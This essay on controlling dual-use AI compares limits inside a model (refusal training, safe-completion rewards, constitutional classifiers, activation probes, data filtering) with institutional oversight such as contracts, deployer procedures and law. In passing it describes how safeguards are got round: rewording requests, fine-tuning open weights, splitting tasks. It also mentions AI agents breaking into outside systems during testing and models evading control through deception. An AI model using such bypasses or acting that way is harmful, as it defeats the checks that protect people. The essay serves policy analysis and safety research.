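# Whether dual-use AI can be controlled through limits in the model or needs institutional oversight

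## What dual-use AI is and where limits on it can be placed

A technology is dual-use when it can bring society large benefits and can also do serious harm. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), a workshop paper on simulating populations with language models, traces the idea to nuclear and life-science research. Export-control officials use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military applications. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on trade in such goods, covers sensors, lasers and avionics, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. For AI, the term is more useful when applied to a single capability than to a whole product. A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, serves legitimate ends and also harmful or prohibited ones.

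Until recently, regulators mostly dealt with AI systems that did one job each, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems task-specific. Their developers choose a task, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and train a system to reproduce those answers. For another task, they usually have to start again. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, although nobody built it for any one of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives summarising text, generating images and writing computer code as examples. To make a general-purpose language model, developers hide words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill them in. The internal representation the model develops can then be used for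 tasks it wasn't trained on.

Dual-use AI is harder to control when it is general-purpose. The purpose of a task-specific system is easy to see. An agency that wanted to link people's records once had to buy or commission software to do it, and somebody could object to the purchase. An agency with a general-purpose model can already link records using the same model that drafts its memos. A new use takes only one prompt, and nobody has to build or approve anything first.

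Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is a poor target for regulation. The same model can be used to write children's stories, draft legal documents and rank job applicants, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. Only technical properties stay constant across uses, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Rules based on these properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

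One of the two main views is that developers can keep permitted and prohibited work apart by limiting what a model will output. They can set these limits through training, by leaving material out of the training data, or by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. The other view is that whether work is permitted depends on who uses the output and for what, which only institutional oversight can address. Such oversight consists of rules for the people who buy, deploy and use AI, and bodies able to check compliance and enforce the rules. The two approaches are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly over which can be relied on to keep permitted and prohibited work apart.

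### The 2023 definition and what followed it

The US government once had an official definition of the models at issue, set out in the White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that trains on broad data, generally learns by self-supervision (the fill-in-the-blank method described above), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding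 and exploiting vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception.

The definition also covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". It therefore took in what a model could do without its safeguards, which mattered in practice because safeguards can be removed or bypassed. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that adversaries can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, by training it a little further. Users also get around some safeguards in closed models.

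President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Its closest successor is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" using a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly authorises no licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

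Neither definition mentions linking personal records. The 2023 order addressed this in a separate passage on privacy, which noted that AI makes it easier to re-identify people and infer their locations and habits. The 2026 threshold covers only cyber capabilities.

The 2023 order also told NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance for developers. NIST released the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), five days before the order's rescission. The guidance is voluntary, and it treats misuse risk as depending not only on the model but also on attackers' motives and resources, how companies build models into applications, and society's defences. Causing harm usually takes a chain of steps, and a model helps with only some of them, so controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the developer does. The first draft, from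 July 2024, mentioned the other parties in the supply chain only briefly, while the second has a section on the roles of cloud providers, model hosts, deployers, auditors and others.

NIST still concentrates on the original developer because the developer knows most about the model's design, and a measure it takes early can reduce risk in every later application. Supporters of model-level restrictions can use this argument. But the draft focuses on adversaries who want to obtain a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or create abusive images. It treats government agencies as coordinators and enforcers, and it hardly addresses the possibility that a customer in good standing uses a licensed model against the public.

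### Seven places for a limit

Suppose a user uploads three files containing phone locations, card purchases and travel bookings, and asks a general-purpose model to match the rows that belong to the same person, name each person, and describe that person's routine, contacts and unusual trips. The same request, word for word, could come from a bank's fraud investigator tracing a ring that uses stolen cards, a foreign-intelligence analyst mapping a smuggling network abroad, or an agency watching its own citizens, such as those who attend protests.

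The example is close to real practice. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that US agencies buy location, browsing and financial data from commercial brokers, and were combining such data before language models arrived. Older tools matched records on a shared identifier such as a name or telephone number. Language models can also identify people from what they write and how they write it, process unsorted documents, and start from a trait to find everyone who has it. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI can assemble scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

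Somebody could try to stop the third request, while letting the first two through, at any of seven places.

| Place | Who controls it | What that party has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | The content of the data, before any user exists |
| Trained model | The developer | The conversation, with whatever the user says about purpose |
| Filters around the model | The developer, or whoever runs the system | The conversation, and patterns across many of them if the operator keeps records |
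| Account and access system | The developer or a cloud provider | The customer's identity and declared purpose, perhaps verified |
| Contract | Seller and buyer | The uses they foresee at signing, then what the buyer discloses |
| Deployer's own procedures | The organisation that puts the model to work | The employee, the case, the source of the records and the fate of the result |
| Public law | Legislatures, courts and regulators | What they can compel, usually after the event |

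Developers can filter a model's training data so that it never acquires certain abilities. NIST suggests removing biological sequence data, for instance. This approach suits dangers that depend on a body of knowledge that can be separated from the rest, but record-linking does not depend on such knowledge. Matching rows across tables is ordinary office work, and a model that could not do it would be useless to accountants and epidemiologists. Removing personal information from the training data would not help either, because the user supplies the records in the example.

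Limits in the trained model can at least act on the request itself. A developer could use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, to make it turn down anyone who asks for a list of protesters. But an agency can avoid mentioning protesters by asking for everyone whose phone was in a given square on a given afternoon, and a fraud investigator might ask for that too. NIST calls safeguards of this kind "often brittle", because models trained to decline a request will often comply once somebody rewords it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is also not enough in cybersecurity, where the same help serves defence and attack. It still proposes a model-level remedy, which is to judge each prompt on several dimensions of what it would contribute to either side.

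Filters use a classifier, a separate model that checks the same text as the main model and labels requests or answers as allowed or not. An operator that keeps records can also compare conversations and pass suspicious cases to a human reviewer. Records can show, for example, that someone requested ten thousand profiles in a night rather than ten. Volume is weak evidence of purpose, though, since a large bank and a foreign-intelligence service both work in bulk.

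Limits in the account and access system apply to the person rather than the text. The developer can restrict its strongest or least restricted models to customers whose identity it has checked. This separates the bank from the agency quite well, but it does much less to separate the analyst from the agency, because the two may work in the same building. Just Security reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency, whose work is foreign intelligence, has received commercial location data that includes devices in the United States.

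A contract can draw that finer line because its terms can specify where the data comes from and whom it describes. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reported that in 2026 talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic accepted NSA use of its model on material collected under foreign-intelligence law but balked at the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. Both uses rely on the same ability. After signing, however, the seller knows only what the buyer chooses to report and what its own monitoring picks up.

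The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, knows far more. It can see which employee made the request, under which case, where the records came from, and what happened to the people in the profiles. It can also require a written justification before anyone runs a search. A 2024 US policy framework for commercially available data lists controls of this kind but, as Just Security points out, lets each agency decide which ones it needs. The bank's compliance office and the intelligence service's lawyers may apply such controls well. In the third case, however, the deployer is the body that the limit is meant to restrain.

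The remaining place for limits is public law, which binds every deployer whatever model it uses and can compel disclosure. In the United States, it is unclear whether the law forbids the third request. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of location history, and in June 2026 it extended the reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies answer that the rule covers records they compel companies to hand over, not records they buy. A bill to close this gap passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Calling a use "prohibited" can therefore mean that a statute, a contract or only a developer's usage policy (its written rules for customers) forbids it, and these do not always agree.

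Open-weight models leave fewer places to put limits. According to NTIA, a developer that releases the weights can no longer control or monitor its users. It also cannot take the model back. Users can bypass the developer's filters and accounts and train away the model's refusals, and licence terms are hard to enforce. The model may still lack knowledge that the developer left out of the training data, at least for a while. Any other limits have to come from deployers and the law.

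### The two questions

Further down the list, the party in control tends to know more about the purpose of a request but tends to be further from the developer, who could have stopped it in advance. Whether moving control down the list is worthwhile depends on how well a model can separate permitted from prohibited uses with the information available to it. The records example suggests that the two are sometimes too close to separate, but it is only one example, and it favours people who doubt model-level restrictions. A request for help with a biological weapon may leave much less room for an innocent reading, and cybersecurity may fall somewhere between. The answer could well differ by field, and it could change as models get better at weighing context.

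If the uses do lie too close together for limits in the model to separate them, institutions would have to oversee them. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses and their effects, and the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. For the three profile requests, someone other than the user would have to establish where the records came from, whose they are and what happens to the result, and have the power to stop the work. Buyers would have to write these checks into contracts, deployers would have to keep records that an outsider can inspect, and a court or regulator would have to be able to act on them. This would apply to classified networks as well as banks.

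## The case for limits built into the model

Supporters of limits built into the model argue that these act before the user gets an answer, whereas auditors and courts mostly learn of a prohibited use after it has happened. A late remedy can still help someone whose records were searched unlawfully, but it does little once somebody has deliberately started an epidemic. Built-in limits also apply to every request, whether or not anyone suspects the user.

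Filtering also takes little computation per request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic tried out on a month of real traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filter flagged one request in two thousand and added about 3.5 percent as much computation as the previous generation of filters had.

Developers can also act without waiting for a law. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did so with GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A legislature would struggle to act on such a suspicion before the product came out. But a company can drop a voluntary safeguard as quickly as it adopted it.

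Some limits also work where no inspector can be present. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the only limits that come with it are those the developer built in during training.

Finally, the developer knows best where the model is unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes tests by specialists in chemical and biological defence on a version without safeguards. They found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that stayed too optimistic until somebody challenged them. Testers who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, while the others carried them forward. A buyer would have trouble learning this from a demonstration. Even METR, an outside group that assessed the same model's ability to do AI research, relied largely on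 information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. But a developer can know all this about the model and still know very little about what a particular customer intends to do.

### Training the model to refuse or to answer safely

Refusal training treats every request as safe or unsafe, and teaches the model to answer the safe ones in full and decline the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models. The developers attached the relevant policy to a request and told a model to consult it before answering. They recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and discarded examples that a second model judged unsafe. They then trained on the remaining examples with the policy removed, so that the model learned to apply it from memory. Reinforcement learning later rewarded the model for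 correctly refusing or complying.

The weakness of this method is that the model decides whether to answer based on the intent that the wording suggests. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical figures on igniting a fireworks compound in two different wordings. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one. Models also cannot check what users say about themselves, and newer models are not always more careful about such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models.

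With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions, which judge the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between three responses: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates how well the answer complies with the policy (s) and another rates how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

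r = h × s

A perfectly helpful answer to a dangerous question scores 1 × 0 = 0 if it severely breaks the policy. A curt refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a general explanation that points to the relevant safety standards might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows.

OpenAI rewrote the policy to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it may not help carry out a theft. If the user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even information that it would otherwise give.

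To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful overall, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as the refusal-trained model and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. An AI grader scored these tests using OpenAI's policy, and this might have favoured a model trained on that policy. But human reviewers who had not seen the policy also found the safe-completion model more helpful and about as safe.

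The two scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer. This is enough when the danger lies in the detail, because the model can give an outline and withhold the rest. It does not help much with the record-linking request. The bank's fraud investigator cannot use a general account of how to link records, and a complete set of profiles is as useful to an agency watching protesters as it is to the bank. OpenAI's policy bars models from helping to locate or disclose other people's private information, but if applied strictly, that rule would stop the investigator as well.

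### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier can be stricter than the main model because filtering is its only function. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes one. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They then add ordinary harmless text and train the classifier on all of it. When a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and train a new classifier without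 changing the main model.

The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computation.

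A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that shows up only next to the question. In the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues therefore have the classifier judge the two together. This takes more computing power, so they put a much cheaper check in front of it. The check is a probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes anyway while it processes text:

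p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this method takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model.

A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, but the probe's training label covers the whole exchange. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

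In the trial on Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combined the two scores to reach a decision. Because the full classifier runs on so few requests, the system can cover all traffic with little compute.

A classifier of this kind still has no information about who the customer is or what happens to the answer, and it cannot connect requests spread over several accounts. How well such safeguards resist attack also depends heavily on who builds them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold between leading models.

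### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals and classifiers hold back a capability the model has, while data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They had another language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and were kept without further review. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keywords caught, over 8 percent of the total.

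The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models given the best safeguards after training, which is filtering's main attraction for open-weight models.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents, which discards useful text when only a few sentences are dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens. A classifier labels each token, and training either skips the flagged ones or replaces them with a placeholder. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping general biology. In the largest model (1.8 billion parameters), filtering tokens made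 learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for filtering documents. The effect grew with model size. These results are encouraging, though leading models are far larger than any they tested.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This counts against the worry that a model may need to know about a danger to recognise and refuse it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further and trains the model against the unwanted material while it learns everything else. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

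Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered ones. A model with web search could find such passages itself. The team replies that a user who can find the page with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so when the model combines thousands of records, as in the surveillance example.

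O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Developers of specialised biological models have relied on filtering most. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's leave out a large set of viral proteins. It is not yet clear that the results from language models carry over to these biological models.

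Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the knowledge in the model but training the model to refuse unless a special marker is present, one that the company's software can insert but users cannot. This keeps the model useful to approved researchers but gives up the main advantage of filtering, because the knowledge is still there for anyone who gets around the marker. Someone who has downloaded the model could insert the marker themselves.

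### Which prohibited uses suit this approach

The case for built-in limits is strongest for the production of biological weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, a person without training would need reliably correct information from a model, because they could not spot the mistakes. They would also need help with nearly all of the many steps, and instructions more specific than general knowledge. A safeguard that blocks enough of the steps, or makes the answers vague enough, is therefore likely to make the project fail even if some requests get through.

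The surveillance example differs because an agency that obtains one list of the people at a protest already has what it wanted. A safeguard that stops most such requests may therefore still fail to prevent the harm. The agency also employs people who can check the list for errors.

Biological weapons suit built-in limits for two other reasons. The dangerous content is specific enough for a developer to describe in written rules or filter out of a training set. Few people have a legitimate need for it, so refusing everyone doesn't affect most users. Neither reason applies to linking records, which is ordinary office work.

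Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that even in biology, beneficial and harmful work are often hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. The case for strict limits therefore depends partly on weighing the harm they could prevent against the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic accepted that it would frustrate many of these users because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. That reasoning weakens as the possible harm gets smaller or the number of legitimate users grows.

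### The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is open to the public, and Mythos goes to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its protections are classifiers that run during the conversation, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, procedures for responding quickly to new attacks, and security against theft of the weights.

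For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses the same two-step design of probe and classifier. When the system blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it on most interfaces, so Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. The limits therefore greatly reduce the cyber capability available to ordinary users, though anyone can still use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

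The biology safeguards were much broader at first. Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the limit served a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and promised professional researchers a separate way to access its strongest models.

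OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models describes what the company calls a safety stack, which includes safety training and new classifiers that read the activations of the models Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to continue, according to a summary by the security vendor NeuralTrust. Another monitor picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a model trained to reason about safety. OpenAI also runs automated checks for suspicious patterns across conversations.

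OpenAI justifies the layers by the number of steps an attacker has to complete, much as Sharma and colleagues justify classifiers. It deliberately started with strict settings. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry blocked requests on a weaker model. In August, OpenAI applied the same safeguards to updated versions of Sol and of a third model, Luna, and it rates both as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity.

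Both companies keep their most sensitive capabilities in biology and cybersecurity for users they have vetted, even though these are the two fields where the case for built-in limits is strongest. They vet users because a limit strict enough to stop an attacker also stops vaccine researchers and security engineers, and a developer can't make exceptions for those people without finding out who they are.

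## The case that safety depends on the setting of use

Anthropic and OpenAI vet some of their users because the text of a request often does not show whether it is legitimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, had already built a general argument on this point. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is mostly about misuse, from fraud to cheating on homework, and its argument has four steps:

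1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually has no information about that.
3. Anyone who intends to misuse the output can make sure the model never gets the information.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

Proponents' clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might warn of a close deadline and ask the reader to open a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. The only model certain to write no phishing emails is one that writes no emails at all, which would also rule out legitimate uses such as marketing.

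They see the same pattern in biology and disinformation. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about methods that other bioengineers use too, and a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Research they cite found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did, so even a model that never stated a falsehood would be useful to a propagandist.

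The requests in Narayanan and Kapoor's examples break no rule, so they don't require a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that developers might be able to fix jailbreaks, but better refusal training would not catch these requests.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains in more detail how attackers withhold information. An attack on a company's employee may involve searching social media, choosing a target, writing a message and getting into an account with a stolen password. The essay argues that each task is innocent on its own, and that only the attacker's own software, which connects the tasks, contains the plan. This seems too generous about the stolen password, since using one is hard to mistake for ordinary work. The argument also assumes that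 the attacker splits up the job. A single AI agent given the whole job would have good evidence of its purpose.

A larger gap in the argument is that a developer can block two uses even if its model can't distinguish them. Whether that is sensible depends on how much honest users lose. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, as content that is bad whatever anyone does with it. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but added that many developers refuse to generate any nude images and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write emails would not be. So a limit can be worth having even when the model has no information about the user's purpose. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Fable 5's first biology safeguards, though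 honest users lost much more in that case.

A model can also be given more information about its users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or harmful, and that users can easily fake any context a safety system infers from their words. It proposes getting the context from checks on the user instead, such as proof of affiliation with an institution. Such checks would help against an impostor who claims to be a vaccine researcher, but would do little about a genuine government agency that wants a list of protesters.

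### Defences downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. The main one is to put defences where attackers use a model's output. The defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

They also want assessors to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. With a larger group of researchers, they had found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial risk of non-consensual intimate images. The finding on software flaws is no longer a good guide to leading models, as Mythos 5.1's Firefox exploits show.

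The other two recommendations concern red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, because someone always can, and to study what new abilities it gives attackers, so that defenders get some warning. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer that builds the best hacking system it can from its own model may discover a danger it can't prevent, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. Anthropic's decision to publish its Firefox result counts somewhat against this worry, although Anthropic could point to its safeguards and vetted access.

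They do leave the developer, or whoever hosts the model, the important job of monitoring and reporting misuse, and they would require every host to meet standards for this work. Reviewing an account's history is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can read hundreds of requests together and may have the finished attack as evidence.

Most of these defences are designed for attackers who are outsiders. Email scanners work because the recipient's side runs them, but a protester can install little that would stop an agency from linking purchased location records. *AI as Normal Technology* counts mass surveillance among the risks that matter most if AI develops like earlier technologies. But it leaves out military AI, and the defences it describes are for phishing, hacking and biological weapons.

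The 2025 essay is more skeptical of safeguards in the model than the 2024 one. It calls the brittleness of refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable. It also warns that a model trained to be useless for finding bugs would not help defenders, while determined attackers could train their own. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not oppose training models to refuse, which reduces harmful or biased output and makes attacks somewhat harder for casual attackers.

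Their later work focuses more on government restrictions on releasing models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access may therefore help for a short time, and they would use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids and to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. They admit that the US government has an underwhelming record on this kind of work. This is a serious weakness in the case for downstream defences, because a developer can add a classifier in weeks, while a hospital may wait years for the money to replace its software.

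After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during testing, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now favour a broad range of defences "of which alignment is only one part", but they still want society's resilience to be central.

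### O'Keefe's reply

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered the 2024 essay within two months. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) concludes that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use. O'Keefe says that finding the best place for a measure takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either kind do not help.

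O'Keefe's conclusion is compatible with the claims that harm depends on context, that models often lack that context, and that misusers can withhold it. It rejects only the general rule about where defences belong that is drawn from those claims. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to the rule, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether to start from a presumption against placing defences in the model or to judge each danger separately. The case of intimate images favours O'Keefe, because it was settled by how much would be lost by refusing, which differs from one danger to the next.

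O'Keefe has since defended a more ambitious kind of limit. *Law-Following AI*, written with several co-authors, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. O'Keefe and his co-authors say that legal scholars have underestimated how well AI can reason about laws written in ordinary language. They may be right, but an agent also needs the facts. It could know the law on location data perfectly and still not know whether an agency bought a set of phone records or compelled a company to hand them over, because the agency decides what to tell it. An agent that follows the law also has no clear reason to refuse a search that the law does not clearly forbid.

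### General-purpose models as a target for regulation

Legislators have to choose what a rule on AI should apply to. Wang and colleagues identify four differences between general-purpose and task-specific AI that make general-purpose models a poor target for regulation. One is generality, because no single regulatory aim fits every use of a general-purpose model.

General-purpose models are also harder to test than systems built for one task. An evaluator can test a tenant-screening system by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of past cases held back from training, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators use collections of sample problems, but the results are often a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job. A customer who retrains the model or rewrites its instructions can change the results again.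 Wang and colleagues therefore fault California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers normally show that a system is safe for a specific use in a defined environment. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. Car industry standards allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing its use. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model, because one design might drive a single wheel or a whole axle.

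General-purpose AI also raises legal problems that task-specific systems rarely did, including copied material in a model's output, defamation, cloned voices and help with weapons. Copyright law has its own tests for fair use, while weapons control relies on precaution and control of materials. Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI law could draw properly on such different expertise.

The remaining difference is the number of companies between the developer and the harm. The developer of a tenant-screening system usually knows how it will be used. A general-purpose model may pass through one company that retrains it and another that builds it into a product, so the original developer may be unable to foresee the final use. Courts are reluctant to hold makers of general tools, such as telephones, liable for what users do with them. US product law has a rule for suppliers of components,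 but it depends on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product, which retraining makes harder. Wang and colleagues do not excuse the original developers, who are few, powerful and still in control of the core system.

Rules about technical features can also push companies towards technology that is no safer. European law put strict controls on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods achieved similar results without falling under the strict controls, and they may carry comparable or greater risks.

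Wang and colleagues still accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules on conduct must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. They suggest that a duty to filter out intimate images of real people might qualify, because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. A rule against helping with biological weapons may also qualify. A duty to make models refuse to link personal records would probably fail the first condition, because a legislature can directly regulate what agencies buy and search. These conditions concern what the law should require, so a developer could accept them and still decide to limit its own model.

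### Whether Anthropic relied too much on technology

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a March commentary, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, blames the conflict partly on Anthropic's belief that engineering can prevent bad uses of a model. The group places Anthropic among those who try to build values and social controls into technical systems when they should look to institutions. It calls technology "a crude instrument" for controlling moral behaviour because built-in controls don't account for the context of real activities. The group therefore thinks the Pentagon had a legitimate concern that a restriction inside the model might block something it needed to do.

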